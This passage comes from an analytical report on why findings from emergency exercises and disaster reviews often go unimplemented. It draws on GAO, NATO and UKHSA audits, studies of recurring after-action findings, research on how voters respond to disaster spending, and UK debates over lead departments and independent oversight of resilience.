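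Homeland Security has since introduced a Continuous Improvement Program and an Issue Resolution System, according to the website Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. These set priorities and deadlines for after-action reports on disasters. The research service suggested that Congress might want to examine whether they capture and implement lessons adequately. The government doesn't release the results of its national exercises, so outsiders can't calculate a completion rate for them.

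NATO has a clearer chain of command than the US civil departments, yet its auditors found a similar gap. NATO's *IBAN Performance Audit Report* (2017) says the alliance has two strategic commands, one for operations and one for "transformation", which includes training. The head of the transformation command could approve an action plan after an exercise, but that approval did not oblige any headquarters under the operations command to act. The transformation command had to make a separate, formal request. During an exercise, the participating headquarters reported through a single temporary reporting line. Afterwards they returned to their peacetime commanders, and the officer who had conducted the exercise might no longer be able to find out what the other headquarters had done. No one person or office was responsible for seeing an exercise's lessons through.

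### Recommendations whose owner disappeared

GAO made 16 recommendations in 2021, four to each of four departments. The department heads sat on the Biodefense Steering Committee, which oversaw a working group called the Biodefense Coordination Team. The auditors wanted the team to define the capabilities needed for a major biological incident, set priorities for exercises, issue guidance on reporting, and monitor results across the government. Monitoring would include looking for root causes and naming the agencies responsible for dealing with them. Three departments agreed to their recommendations, and Defense agreed in part.

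GAO now lists all 16 recommendations as "Closed – No Longer Valid". The committee and the team ceased to exist under the 2022 National Biodefense Strategy, which put the White House in charge, and GAO found that nobody had inherited their responsibilities. The four departments no longer had the authority to carry out the recommendations.

Unlike the unimplemented findings described earlier, nobody rejected these recommendations and their owners were clear, but a reorganisation removed the bodies through which the owners were to act. The White House may be doing some of the same work under another name, and GAO planned to keep monitoring the new strategy. Still, a count that treated every "closed" recommendation as implemented would include these 16 as successes.

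In February 2009 GAO had recommended an earlier version of the idea, in which HHS, Agriculture and the Interior Department would periodically review what agencies had written after outbreaks of diseases that pass between animals and people, looking for common problems. That also failed, and GAO eventually closed the recommendations as not implemented.

GAO's own biodefence recommendations, which are separate from exercise findings, have also been implemented slowly. GAO reported that 25 of 29 were still open in January 2022 and that 21 of 29 were unimplemented by March 2023.

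### Whether anyone tested the remedy

Validation was the weakest part of the military programmes that GAO examined in 1995. The Navy did not require it, and the Army did not formally do it, although it planned to start. The Air Force told its major commands to validate remedies, but only two of the four the auditors contacted had a procedure for doing so. The Joint Staff allowed officials to close a problem without a test if senior officers judged that the corrective actions were complete and had worked.

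Regional commanders seldom used their exercises to check whether earlier fixes worked. They were not required to, and they had too little time to analyse old problems before planning the next exercise. The Defense Department replied that testing is not always the right way to validate a fix. GAO accepted this and softened its recommendation, but it still considered the lack of testing a major reason why problems came back.

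The problems recurred. Joint Staff officials said that poor training on the system for planning military transport had come up in almost every exercise since the early 1980s. An Air Force report on the operation in Somalia stated that exercises and earlier operations had already documented almost every problem there, and concluded: "We end up paying again to achieve the same undesirable results." The evidence that testing would have prevented this is weaker, because GAO did not compare tested remedies with untested ones, and the services also lacked staff, training and agreed priorities. The department attributed many of the audit's findings to limited resources.

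The Army had the only measured success. It analysed friendly-fire incidents at its National Training Center from 1990 to 1993 and wrote a plan to reduce them, and the number of incidents fell by more than half. GAO dates the fall from the start of the plan in one passage and from 1990 in another, so part of it may have come before the plan. Even so, the Army could see a change because it had counted the same kind of mistake year after year. The Navy's database could not have shown a similar change because it left out any lesson that resembled an earlier one.

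Exercise planners have a good reason not to retest every remedy. FEMA argued that changing the threat each year tests more of the system over time. Top Officials 4, a national exercise that simulated a radiological bomb exploding near a power plant, produced 54 corrective actions. Planners carried ten of them into the next national exercise, in 2009, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General. That exercise was about keeping terrorists out of the country, and most of the other actions concerned radiological events, response or recovery. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency also ran exercises on radiological response and recovery in 2009 and 2010.

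The drawback is that years may pass before a suitable scenario comes up for a remedy. The ten actions that planners did include were also undemanding. Five required agencies only to "consider", "evaluate" or "investigate" something, such as using web conferences to supplement telephone calls. The DHS Office of Inspector General lists the parts of the 2009 exercise in which the ten actions came up but doesn't give the results.

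Even where exercises are frequent, a command can't always test a remedy in the next one. NATO officials told the auditors that planning for one exercise often began before the lessons of the previous one were ready, so a command might wait a year or more. By then, the officers who understood the problem might have returned to their own countries.

### Three lessons learned out of 142

NATO had formally recognised only 3 of its 142 lessons as learned by the end of September 2015, the lowest completion rate among these audits. The auditors studied one major exercise from 2013 and four from 2014, which NATO had used to judge whether its forces were ready. The lessons were often specific. In one exercise, the headquarters had no team to track civilian casualties.

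Some of the other 139 problems may have been worked on. Some exercise reports described lessons as addressed or closed, but the audit gives no total for these. The alliance's central portal still listed 2 of the 3 successes as only identified. Several headquarters also had separate teams that fixed problems quickly during exercises without the analysis and paperwork the official process required, so their fixes might never have been counted.

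The lessons were also fairly recent. A progress report was due 90 days after each exercise, and the reports for the 2014 exercises were 189 to 399 days late, so those exercises had ended roughly 9 to 16 months before the auditors counted the lessons. Any lessons that needed a system-wide change could still have been on schedule. The late reports are stronger evidence of neglect. Senior officers were not enforcing the deadlines, and one official at a strategic command said there was no guidance on what to do with progress reports.

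The portal as a whole held 769 files labelled as lessons identified and 91 labelled as lessons learned. The completion rate these figures imply, about 11%, is unreliable because the auditors doubted the accuracy of the portal's data and commands did not upload everything.

The audit is dated March 2016. Eighteen months later, NATO's governing council decided to accept its recommendations and publish it. By then the military commands had begun an improvement plan with 56 actions, to be finished by 2019.

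### How one agency's rate doubled

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), the successor to Public Health England, publishes its own figures on follow-up. They come from the agency's managers rather than outside auditors, but they track the same group of lessons over time.

UKHSA's *Annual Summary of Major Incident Learning* (2023) covered 266 lessons collected between January and September 2023. Staff had completed 89 (33%). Another 103 were in progress, and the remaining 74 were awaiting clarification, belonged to another body such as NHS England, or needed no action. Only 38 of the 266 came from exercises, and the agency does not give a separate completion rate for those. Most of the others came from debriefs after real incidents, including mpox and avian flu.

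Staff had completed a larger share of the lessons that were expected to take less time: 63 of the 142 expected to take up to a month (44%), 24 of the 83 expected to take up to three months (29%), and 2 of the 41 expected to take more than six months (5%). Some of the lessons were only about two months old when the agency reported, so the low rate for the last group is unsurprising.

By 31 December 2024 the rate had doubled to 66%, with 139 of 210 lessons complete. According to UKHSA (2025), a new team had merged duplicates, which reduced the total from 266 lessons to 247, and had then rejected 37 because they were not specific, measurable or achievable enough. Both steps were sensible, but they also raised the rate. It would be 56% with the rejected lessons included and 52% against the original 266, although the 52% slightly understates progress because some of the merged duplicates had been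 completed. On any of these measures, the agency made substantial progress in a little over a year.

Of the 37 rejected lessons, 33 were in the long-term group. Rejecting a vague, ambitious lesson may be right because it is difficult to act on, but the weakness behind it might still exist. Twenty-three lessons that should have taken less than three months were unfinished more than a year after UKHSA had collected them. UKHSA had revised its timescales in the meantime, so it is unclear when the three months began.

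"Completed" here means the agency had finished the action. UKHSA described Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise planned for 2025, as a chance to validate what it had learned from earlier incidents and from Covid-19. According to ADPH's *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026), the government used early findings from Pegasus in a strategy it published in March 2026, and the full report is due in winter 2026. Until that report appears, readers can't tell how many of the 139 completed actions worked when tested.

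### Why the rates cannot be averaged

| Source and date of count | What it covered | What counted as complete | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, September 2015 | 142 lessons from 5 military exercises | Formal recognition as a lesson learned | 3 (2%) |
| UKHSA, 2023 | 266 lessons, 38 of them from exercises | The agency had finished the action | 89 (33%) |
| UKHSA, December 2024 | The 210 lessons left after merging and rejection | The agency had finished the action | 139 (66%) |
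| GAO, March 2023 | 29 of its own recommendations on biodefence | No longer listed as unimplemented | 8 (28%) |
| DHS Office of Inspector General, 2010 | 54 corrective actions from one exercise | Completion not measured; planners included the action in the next national exercise | 10 (19%) |
| GAO, 2021 | 155 interagency weaknesses from 19 reports | Not checked | No rate |
| GAO, 1995 | Lessons programmes of four services and the Joint Staff | Not calculated | No rate |

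NATO's 2% and the later UKHSA figure of 66% can't be meaningfully combined, because the two organisations were counting different events. Neither the average of the two rates (34%) nor the pooled rate (142 of 352 lessons, or 40%) describes anything real. UKHSA's rate would probably fall if it had to wait for formal recognition after each remedy, and NATO's would rise if it counted every lesson that a headquarters had reported as addressed. The British tally of 8 Cygnus lessons out of 22 used a third standard.

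The totals, like the definitions, are not comparable. UKHSA removed lessons it considered too vague, and NATO's total left out problems that commands handled elsewhere. One organisation may record a missing telephone number as a lesson, while another may combine several faults in a hospital system into one. Each counts as a single item, though the hospital faults could take years to fix and cost far more.

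The lessons also differed in age when they were counted. Some of UKHSA's were about two months old at its first count and all were at least 15 months old at its second, while most of NATO's came from exercises that had ended 9 to 16 months earlier. A fair comparison would follow each group of lessons for the same length of time. None of these bodies drew a random sample of government exercises. NATO's auditors chose exercises of strategic importance, Congress told the inspector general to examine Top Officials 4, and UKHSA counted its own work.

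The figures are more useful for checking a claim about one organisation. When an official says a department has implemented two-thirds of its lessons, a reader can ask how many lessons it started with, how many it rejected, and how many of the remedies it has tested.

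## Studies of recurring findings in after-action reports

Some researchers have looked for recurring problems in reports on many emergencies, rather than counting closed findings as auditors do. They don't need access to an agency's tracking register, but they usually can't see what the agency did between reports. Most of this work also covers real emergencies, so it provides only indirect evidence about exercises.

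For a long time, hardly anyone studied which findings recurred across after-action reports. *Emergency planning and management in health care* (2013), a British study of research priorities, noted that organisations circulated their incident reports locally, but nobody had tried to compare them in a structured way on a larger scale.

### Donahue and Tuohy's study

In *Lessons We Don't Learn* (2006), Donahue and Tuohy asked whether lessons recur, which ones persist, why responders keep identifying them, and why agencies find them so hard to learn. They also asked how lessons-learned processes work and how agencies could improve those processes.

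They began with informal interviews of experienced responders. They then read 21 reports and papers, mostly on large American emergencies such as the Oklahoma City bombing, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina. They left out military operations and exercises. They called their reading "systematic, but informal", noting the lessons each report highlighted but using no formal coding scheme. They also spent a day with a focus group of eleven incident managers, most of them chief-level officers in fire, police and other emergency services.

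A grid groups the results for eight emergencies under nine headings. Problems with leadership, planning, public relations and resource management appear in all eight. The managers independently named much the same problems, and also cited communications. One fire chief recalled that in New Orleans after Katrina "you couldn't go two blocks" without meeting another agency's command post, with no coordination between them. Others described agencies that spent millions on radios without agreeing how to use them, and neighbouring agencies that each counted the same borrowed equipment in their own reserves.

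This evidence is weaker than the agreement suggests. The researchers asked the managers what problems they saw "on every incident", which presupposes that problems recur. In the grid, 59 of the 72 cells are marked. Any two of the emergencies share about six of the nine headings on average, although they include a school shooting, an outbreak of SARS and the search for debris from the space shuttle Columbia. Different agencies dealt with most of them. A mark doesn't necessarily mean that something went wrong, because some reports praised the leadership or planning that others criticised.

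### Why practitioners thought lessons were lost

The focus group's explanations are more useful than the grid because these managers had tried to carry out the remedies. They said that by the time the reports come out, public attention has faded and leaders have moved on. Local agencies have little money for training and can't easily take crews off duty for it. Different people attend each exercise, so few get to retry what they did badly.

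They also thought agencies practised new procedures too little. An agency would write its report, devise a new procedure and feel that it had dealt with the problem. Under stress, staff who had barely rehearsed the procedure went back to their old habits. A chief from Oklahoma City said that after the bombing his department had believed itself ready for its next major incident, but then had "the same problems all over again".

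The managers gave one example of rapid change. Within eighteen months of the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, police special weapons teams across the country rewrote their procedures for dealing with an active gunman. The managers credited frightened parents everywhere, local police who admitted that they had handled the attack badly, and a national police network that sent the new procedure to every department. By contrast, the fire service took five years, and lost many firefighters, before it established rapid intervention teams to rescue firefighters in trouble, even though many in the service already knew that it needed them.

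Donahue and Tuohy conclude that the main problem is a lack of will and commitment rather than ability. But they also write that problems recur because they are "inherently very difficult to solve", and that professionals would otherwise have solved them long ago. Each explanation probably fits some cases. Police departments could change their own tactics once they wanted to, but a shared command structure requires many agencies to give up some control, and no single chief can order that.

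### Coding 91 public health reports

*Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning* (Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger, 2012) analysed 91 reports from a federal online library, 55 on the H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009–10 and 36 on Hurricanes Katrina, Gustav and Ike. Two reviewers separately sorted statements about problems into themes, then settled their differences by discussion. The analysis covered informing the public, sharing information, and coordinating the response from an emergency operations centre. Six reports contained nothing on any of these tasks.

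| Task | Statements | Most common problems |
|---|---|---|
| Informing the public | 116 | Communication about the vaccine (15%); running a helpline (14%); slow release of information (12%) |
| Sharing information | 81 | Reaching outside partners (31%); lack of training in the technology (27%); keeping track of information (25%) |
| Coordinating the response | 179 | Confusion over roles (23%); poor use of the standard command system (17%); poor situation reports (14%) |

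The percentages are shares of statements, so a long, detailed report counts for more than a short one. The researchers also pooled the reports as if they came from a single source, so they can't show whether any one health department repeated its own mistake. Much of what they found is how common problems were, rather than whether they recurred. Twenty departments could have lacked helpline staff in the autumn of 2009 without any of them having ignored an earlier warning.

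Confusion over roles is the best candidate for a persistent problem, since it accounted for 26% of the pandemic statements on coordination and 18% of the hurricane statements. But the counts also depend on what authors chose to write about. More than 90% of the hurricane reports had no observations about informing the public, which does not necessarily mean that the warnings went well.

### One label, two faults

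Communicating with outside partners was a leading problem in both the pandemic and the hurricanes. During the pandemic, health departments struggled to establish contact with schools, businesses and health care organisations they had not worked with before. One agency had no complete list of the health care providers it needed to reach. During the hurricanes, agencies were already in touch but used terms inconsistently and misunderstood one another's messages.

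A contact list would solve the problem of missing contact details but not that of inconsistent terminology, which needs an agreed vocabulary. A hypothetical department might write a glossary after Katrina in 2005, train its staff to use it, and then find in 2009 that it has no telephone numbers for local clinics. Someone comparing the headings of its two reports would see the same finding twice and might accuse the department of neglect, although it had fixed the terminology problem. The comparison uses only two statements from the hurricane and 23 from the pandemic, so it illustrates how one heading can cover different faults but does not show how common this is.

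Comparing recommendations is more precise than comparing headings. In *Analyzing After-Action Reports From Hurricanes Andrew And Katrina*, Knox (2013) compared the recommendations made after two disasters thirteen years apart. Many of the recommendations after Katrina repeated or modified earlier ones, while others dealt with new issues. Knox took the overlap as evidence that agencies had not learned the lessons. The modified recommendations are hard to interpret, because agencies may have carried out part of the original, or the wording alone may have changed.

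### Other reasons a finding can return

A finding can recur because the problem was only partly fixed. Britain set up the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Programme (JESIP) so that police, fire and ambulance services would work together effectively in major incidents. In January 2015 the programme's ministerial board commissioned a review from the police inspectorate, HMIC. *Review published on how the police, fire and ambulance services work together* reported some good examples, but found that joint working was not yet embedded and that the national picture was "highly inconsistent". The public inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017 later found that JESIP had still not been embedded well enough before the attack. By then Britain had a programme and some improvement, so the repeated finding did not mean that nobody had acted.

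Staff turnover can undo a real repair, but it is a weaker excuse for a recurring finding, because organisations know that people will leave and can plan to train their replacements. The distinction still matters because turnover calls for regular training, while a finding that nobody ever acted on needs someone responsible for fixing it.

Emergencies also differ in how much they demand. A laboratory that doubles its capacity after one outbreak can still run short in another three times as large, and both reports will mention a shortage. Exercise planners create the same effect deliberately when they make each scenario harder than the last.

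Recurrence is much stronger evidence of neglect when the same organisation repeats the same specific fault, under similar demands, after agreeing on a remedy. FEMA's separate briefing during Crimson Contagion, despite an earlier agreement to have a single one, nearly meets these conditions. Few findings in the coded studies are specific enough to check against them.

### Faults that did not return

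Researchers who look only for repeated problems will miss problems that were fixed. Brennan and Abimbola (2024), in *A conceptual learning analysis of paired after action and intra action reviews*, looked for improvement by comparing two reviews of the same kind of emergency in the same country. They searched the World Health Organization's public collection and found only three pairs. Nigeria reviewed its response to Lassa fever, a viral disease, in 2017 and 2018, and South Sudan and Botswana each reviewed their response to Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021.

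In all three countries, the researchers matched problems in the first review with good practice in the second. Some of the matches are closer than others:

| Country | Problem in the first review | Matching entry in the second | Does it show a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | Weak stock management at the national laboratory | The laboratory did not run out of supplies | Yes, according to the reviewers |
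| Nigeria | No isolation centre | Treatment centres had trained teams for Lassa fever | In part; it describes staff rather than isolation areas |
| Botswana | Unclear roles delayed official guidance | A presidential task force coordinated vaccination, with technical support from the health ministry | For vaccination only |
| South Sudan | Poor infection control in the national laboratory | The laboratory monitored the quality of testing in private laboratories | No; this is a different problem |

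One entry for Botswana refers to Lassa fever programmes and repeats text from the Nigerian results, so it probably belongs to Nigeria. Participants also described their own response in the second reviews, and governments that publish two reviews may be unusually keen to improve. Still, these pairs of reviews are evidence that some faults disappear within a year. Nigeria's second review followed the largest Lassa outbreak on record at the time, which makes its improvements more impressive. Brennan and Abimbola suggest that the disease's seasonal return gave officials a reason to act, an incentive that planners for a rare pandemic don't have.

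### Findings that nobody can track

Many reports are too vague to establish whether a fault has returned. Savoia and colleagues found that authors often gave no specific examples of what had gone wrong and did not analyse root causes. One agency recommended that it "create a robust crisis emergency response communication plan" but did not describe what the plan should contain. An official could close that recommendation by producing almost any document. If communication then failed in a different way, the next author could write the same recommendation. Vague reports therefore make repairs less likely and make recurrence look more common than it is.

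Patel (2019), in *Quality Assessment of After Action Reports*, scored 38 American public health reports on eleven criteria, such as using several sources and checking findings with participants. The average score was 5.18 out of 22, and the highest was 16. The 15 reports on exercises averaged 3 points, compared with 6.61 for the 23 on real events. Patel suggests that agencies may put more effort into learning from real emergencies.

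These scores measure research method, and partly how fully each report describes it. Agency staff mostly want the analysis and the corrective actions, so an author may leave out the description of a sound method to keep the report short. None of the eleven criteria covers whether a corrective action has an owner, a deadline or a measurable result. A report could score 3 and still assign a named person to compile a contact list by March, which would be easier to track than a well-researched finding with no owner.

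Newer studies also commonly report complaints that nobody is responsible for acting on exercise findings. In *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises in emergencies* (2025), an interview study, one participant said that even when staff document the results of an exercise, they archive them and nobody tries to correct the weaknesses. A review from the same year, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, describes a few cases in which participants helped write the improvement plan during the exercise, which would let them agree on who was responsible for each correction before leaving.

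Outsiders still have little public evidence to study. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness* (2026) mapped public documents on health emergencies in the European Union and neighbouring countries. Of 21 observations about exercises, learning and recovery, 13 described an established mechanism, 7 included evidence from a completed exercise and only 1 included evidence from a real event.

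### When the report has the wrong cause

A clear finding with an owner can still fail if the person who wrote it misunderstood the problem. The UK Resilience Lessons Digest's *Learning to Manage Lessons* (2024) examined selected volumes and chapters from the public inquiries into the Manchester Arena bombing, the Grenfell Tower fire and Covid-19, and counted 62 references to difficulties in managing lessons. About 35% concerned carrying out a remedy, and 34% concerned identifying the lesson, including cases where people had missed it, misunderstood it or not passed it on. Three disasters are too few to establish a general rate, but the similar shares suggest that poor follow-up may not be the whole problem.

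During a 2008 salmonella outbreak in Alamosa County, Colorado, laboratory tests quickly identified the bacteria, but officials took almost two weeks to trace it to the city's water supply. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* (Stoto, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) reports that the first debrief did not address the causes of that delay. At a later meeting with a neutral facilitator, participants identified poor communication between the health authorities and the agency responsible for drinking water. The lessons then shifted from repairing infrastructure to improving relationships and shared decision-making.

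Better reviews should therefore help, although there is little direct evidence. Stoto and colleagues knew of no systematic research on whether after-action reviews improve the response to public health emergencies. They cite an analysis of 46 studies in other fields, in which debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average compared with a control group. Those studies measured individuals and teams, often in simulators or games. A team can change what it does soon after discussing its mistakes, but a health department may first need money from a legislature or cooperation from another agency.

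### Why authors write vaguely

Some after-action reports are deliberately vague. The managers who met Donahue and Tuohy said that admitting a mistake was politically dangerous for an agency or its leader, so report writers removed the details that would have made a lesson usable. Lawyers might forbid an agency to contribute to a shared database if plaintiffs could use the entries in court. Fear of embarrassment also kept some people away from exercises, where evaluators often criticised participants for missing a "school solution" that nobody had explained to them. The managers expected the problem to get worse if the federal government began using exercises to allocate funds.

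Some experimental evidence supports these fears. Stoto and colleagues describe research on near misses in aviation that combined pilots' own reports with flight simulator experiments on students. Pilots who expected to be held accountable for a near miss wrote less about what they could have done differently. Stoto and colleagues favour a rule that organisations receiving grants must conduct reviews but are not penalised for the findings. Donahue and Tuohy wanted laws to protect people who report mistakes by restricting lawsuits and public access to the reports.

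Fear doesn't account for every poor report. Savoia and colleagues also mention shortages of staff and evaluation expertise, and consultants wrote two of the three best reports in Patel's sample. An author can also include many useful details without blaming anyone, for example by writing that staff had no complete list of clinics and naming the office that will compile one. The managers' defence is more persuasive when the cause was a senior official's decision or a quarrel between agencies, because an accurate report would then have to identify the people responsible, and the author may work for one of them.

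## Evidence on budgets and responsibility

Even a clear and accurate finding needs money and someone to act on it. When a fix never happens, people usually blame a lack of one or the other, and the earlier cases support both explanations. The programme after Exercise Cygnus had named owners, but an official warned in 2017 that it had too few resources. The briefing paper that Exercise Alice called for would have cost very little, but nobody was responsible for writing it.

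Tight budgets and unclear responsibility are incomplete explanations, because governments find money for other things and can make someone responsible whenever they choose. The best evidence on why they don't spend more on preparation comes from research on natural disasters and elections.

### What American voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether presidents gain votes by spending on disasters. They combined county results from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They counted money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, as relief. Their preparedness category included spending on flood defences, firefighter training, and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes.

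Flood-prone counties differ from safe ones in many ways, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time. They removed the national swing at each election and adjusted for disaster damage and the governing party's previous vote. They then tested whether the president's party did better than usual in counties that had received more money than usual in the previous three years.

Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the incumbent party's vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

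Federal budgets followed the same pattern. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. For every dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 election. FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that the emphasis on relief grew partly because critics of the response to disasters such as Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help victims.

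Relief spending won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it met shared needs such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending also meets shared needs, and just 0.4% of it went to individuals. Voters may therefore have been responding to receiving money rather than preferring relief to preparedness. If so, a minister would gain as little from a better recovery plan as from a better flood wall.

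### What a dollar of prevention saved

Healy and Malhotra also compared damage in each county with preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in that spending ($6.7 million nationally) was associated with 0.105% less damage (about $49.4 million), a saving of about $7.37 per dollar within one four-year cycle. Assuming 4% annual interest and a 6% annual loss in the projects' value, they put the total saving at about $15 per dollar.

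Those figures are uncertain. The published margin of error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 saved per dollar spent within a single cycle, although even the low end exceeds the cost. The estimate is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra expected each additional dollar to save less, since governments probably pay for the most urgent projects first.

For exercise findings, the type of spending matters more, because most of the findings in the earlier sections concern the response. When Healy and Malhotra looked separately at money meant to improve the response, including training and contingency planning, they found no significant reduction in damage. They attributed the savings to other kinds of preparedness. However, the damage records covered only property and crops, and a better evacuation could save many lives without reducing damage to either. The $15 figure is therefore a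 poor guide to the value of settling who leads a pandemic response.

None of the preparedness programmes in the data was specifically for disease either. In a later article for Good Authority, Malhotra used the study to explain poor preparation for a pandemic. The argument about votes applies to pandemics more easily than the estimate of savings does.

### Whether voters object to prevention

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short argued that political scientists had misread the public. Healy and Malhotra measured votes rather than opinions, and voters can't reward spending they haven't heard about. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents to a second survey in 2023 had a similar preference, although support for spending more on prevention had fallen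 by 6.6 points.

The 2021 survey also asked about an imaginary governor seeking re-election. In some versions the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, and in others the governor had refused to do so. Extra spending on prevention won the governor 3.3 times as much support as extra spending on relief.

Gilens and colleagues then checked real votes, finding 11 general-election referendums since 1990 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve a measure solely on disaster preparedness. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects over a similar period. With only 11 cases, one different result would have moved the rate by nine points, and some of the votes followed a recent disaster.

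The two studies are compatible because voters learn about the prevention spending from a survey question or ballot paper, whereas in an ordinary election few of them know what the president spent on flood defences. Politicians may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research in which state legislators typically thought the public cared more about relief. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicise prevention, which gives voters less chance to reward it.

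Other research has confirmed the finding on relief more often than the one on preparedness. *Disasters and Elections* (2017) cites studies in which voters punished presidents for storm damage but rewarded them more strongly for declaring a disaster, which can release federal aid. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) found that mayors benefited from a disaster only when it fell close to the election, not when it came six or nine months earlier. But few studies have measured spending on prevention, as Gilens and colleagues point out.

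Better-informed voters might not solve the problem. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational but cannot see politicians' motives. These voters know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, but still re-elect them at very high rates.

### A £50 million fix

Officials who never stand for election face a similar problem. Suppose a fix costs £50 million a year and would save £10 billion in an event with a 2% chance of happening each year. Its expected benefit is £200 million a year, four times its cost.

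An official who stays in post for four years has a 92% chance of seeing no benefit from the £200 million the department will have spent by then, because 0.98 to the fourth power is 0.92. It takes 35 years for the event to become more likely than not. If the fix takes two years to build, it could prove useful only in the official's last two years, and the chance of seeing no benefit rises to 96%.

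A successor has an even stronger reason to cancel the fix, because doing so saves £50 million immediately and the event that would expose the decision has only a 2% chance of happening in any one year. Successors are also often less committed to the fix, because they didn't attend the exercise and may know the project only as a line in the budget.

A change of government can have the same effect. In the late 1990s FEMA ran Project Impact, which gave 57 American communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses. The Bush administration cancelled the program in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. Project Impact had reportedly helped to limit the damage. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the Democratic vote share since the previous election was 1.9 points more favorable in the chosen counties than elsewhere. They couldn't rule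 out other causes, but the result suggests that voters may reward preparation they can see.

Long projects have to continue through several changes of government. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees. The work was due to finish in 1978, then in 1991 and finally in 2008, so it was still incomplete when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

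The example leaves out that some officials will pay for a fix because they think it is right, or because they fear being blamed if the event occurs during their term, as it does in 8% of four-year terms. The incentives make neglect more likely but not inevitable.

### When several departments must pay

Suppose the same fix needs five departments to pay £10 million a year each, and fails unless they all do. If each expects to save £40 million a year if it works, a department should expect to gain by paying if it thinks the chance that the other four will all pay is above 25%. A shared timetable and regular meetings might give them enough confidence to go ahead.

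The problem is harder if the savings go elsewhere. A department that expects to save only £4 million would lose £6 million a year by taking part, even if it were certain the others would take part too. The country would gain £150 million a year after costs, but meetings would not change that department's loss. Someone would have to order it to pay or give it the money.

The NHS plan in Cygnus to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care was probably an example of this. Hospitals would gain the beds, while care providers would have to find extra staff. The health department was responsible for policy on both, but it did not employ the care workers or run the councils that paid for much of the care.

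When such a fix stalls, each department can truthfully report that it is waiting for the others, and no one is accountable for the whole fix. In GAO's sample, 44% of findings concerned more than one department, so shared findings are common, at least in exercises that involve many agencies. The cases also fit this explanation, since the US Strategic Air Command could set up its own airborne command post quickly, while the military's shared computer network went unrepaired for years. But none of the audits compared single-department and shared findings of similar cost, so the size of the effect is unknown.

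### Britain's lead departments

Britain deals with shared responsibility by giving each risk a lead government department, usually the one that handles the subject day to day. The health department leads on pandemics and the energy department on power cuts. The lead department plans for the emergency, but it can't give orders to other departments or spend their budgets.

Hallett concluded in her July 2024 inquiry report that this model was unsuitable for emergencies affecting the whole of government. She wanted the Cabinet Office to lead on those instead. She also proposed an independent statutory body to advise the UK's governments on their preparations and make recommendations. Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, reported that Hallett considered this body the most important of her ten proposals.

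One proposal would have made the Cabinet Office responsible for problems that cross departments, and the other would have had an independent body check on progress. That body could have embarrassed a government that let a programme lapse, but as an adviser it could not have paid for a fix or ordered one.

In its January 2025 response, the government accepted neither proposal in full. It agreed that independent advice was essential but argued that ministers must remain "responsible and accountable for policy and resource allocation decisions". It said it would take more time to find the right arrangement. It kept the lead departments and promised the Cabinet Office a larger role alongside them.

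The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), an update published that July, stated more firmly that the government did not consider a new statutory body necessary, because the National Audit Office, a parliamentary committee and expert panels already provided outside scrutiny. The government would instead ask the UK Resilience Academy, a government training body, to convene further panels under independent chairs. These panels would read plans, interview officials and make recommendations, which the government would publish where security allowed.

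The case for keeping lead departments is stronger than the case against an independent body. The energy department knows the companies that would restore power, and the Cabinet Office argued that duplicating such knowledge at the centre of government would confuse everyone. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told the UK Parliament that departments hold the legal powers, so a central body would have to work through them unless Parliament moved those powers. Ministers' accountability is a less convincing reason to reject the independent body, because it would only have advised, leaving decisions and budgets to ministers.

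The Cabinet Office now jointly leads planning for each of these large risks with the relevant department. It has written operational plans that set out when it would take over a response, which should reduce confusion during an emergency. But joint leadership could still leave each body waiting for the other to pay for a repair. Westminster Brief's *Government Resilience Action Plan* records that one speaker in a Lords debate on the government's plans warned of "nobody taking charge in times of crisis".

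The new panels were due to start work in April 2026 but are behind schedule. That month an MP or peer asked which plans the academy had scrutinised since April 2025. Jarvis (2026), in *UK Resilience Academy*, answered for the Cabinet Office that it had run a pilot in December 2025 ahead of launching the full programme, but named no plans. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report, still describes lead departments as providing "a clear line of accountability".

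In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee concluded in *Are we ready?* that the government "appears complacent" and that most of its many resilience plans and committees do not link up. The committee wants a Cabinet minister whose only job is resilience, supported by a chief resilience officer of the most senior civil service rank. Such a minister would have fewer competing priorities than a health secretary, but would still need a budget, or power over other departments' budgets, to make a reluctant department pay.

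### Plans and lessons as symbols

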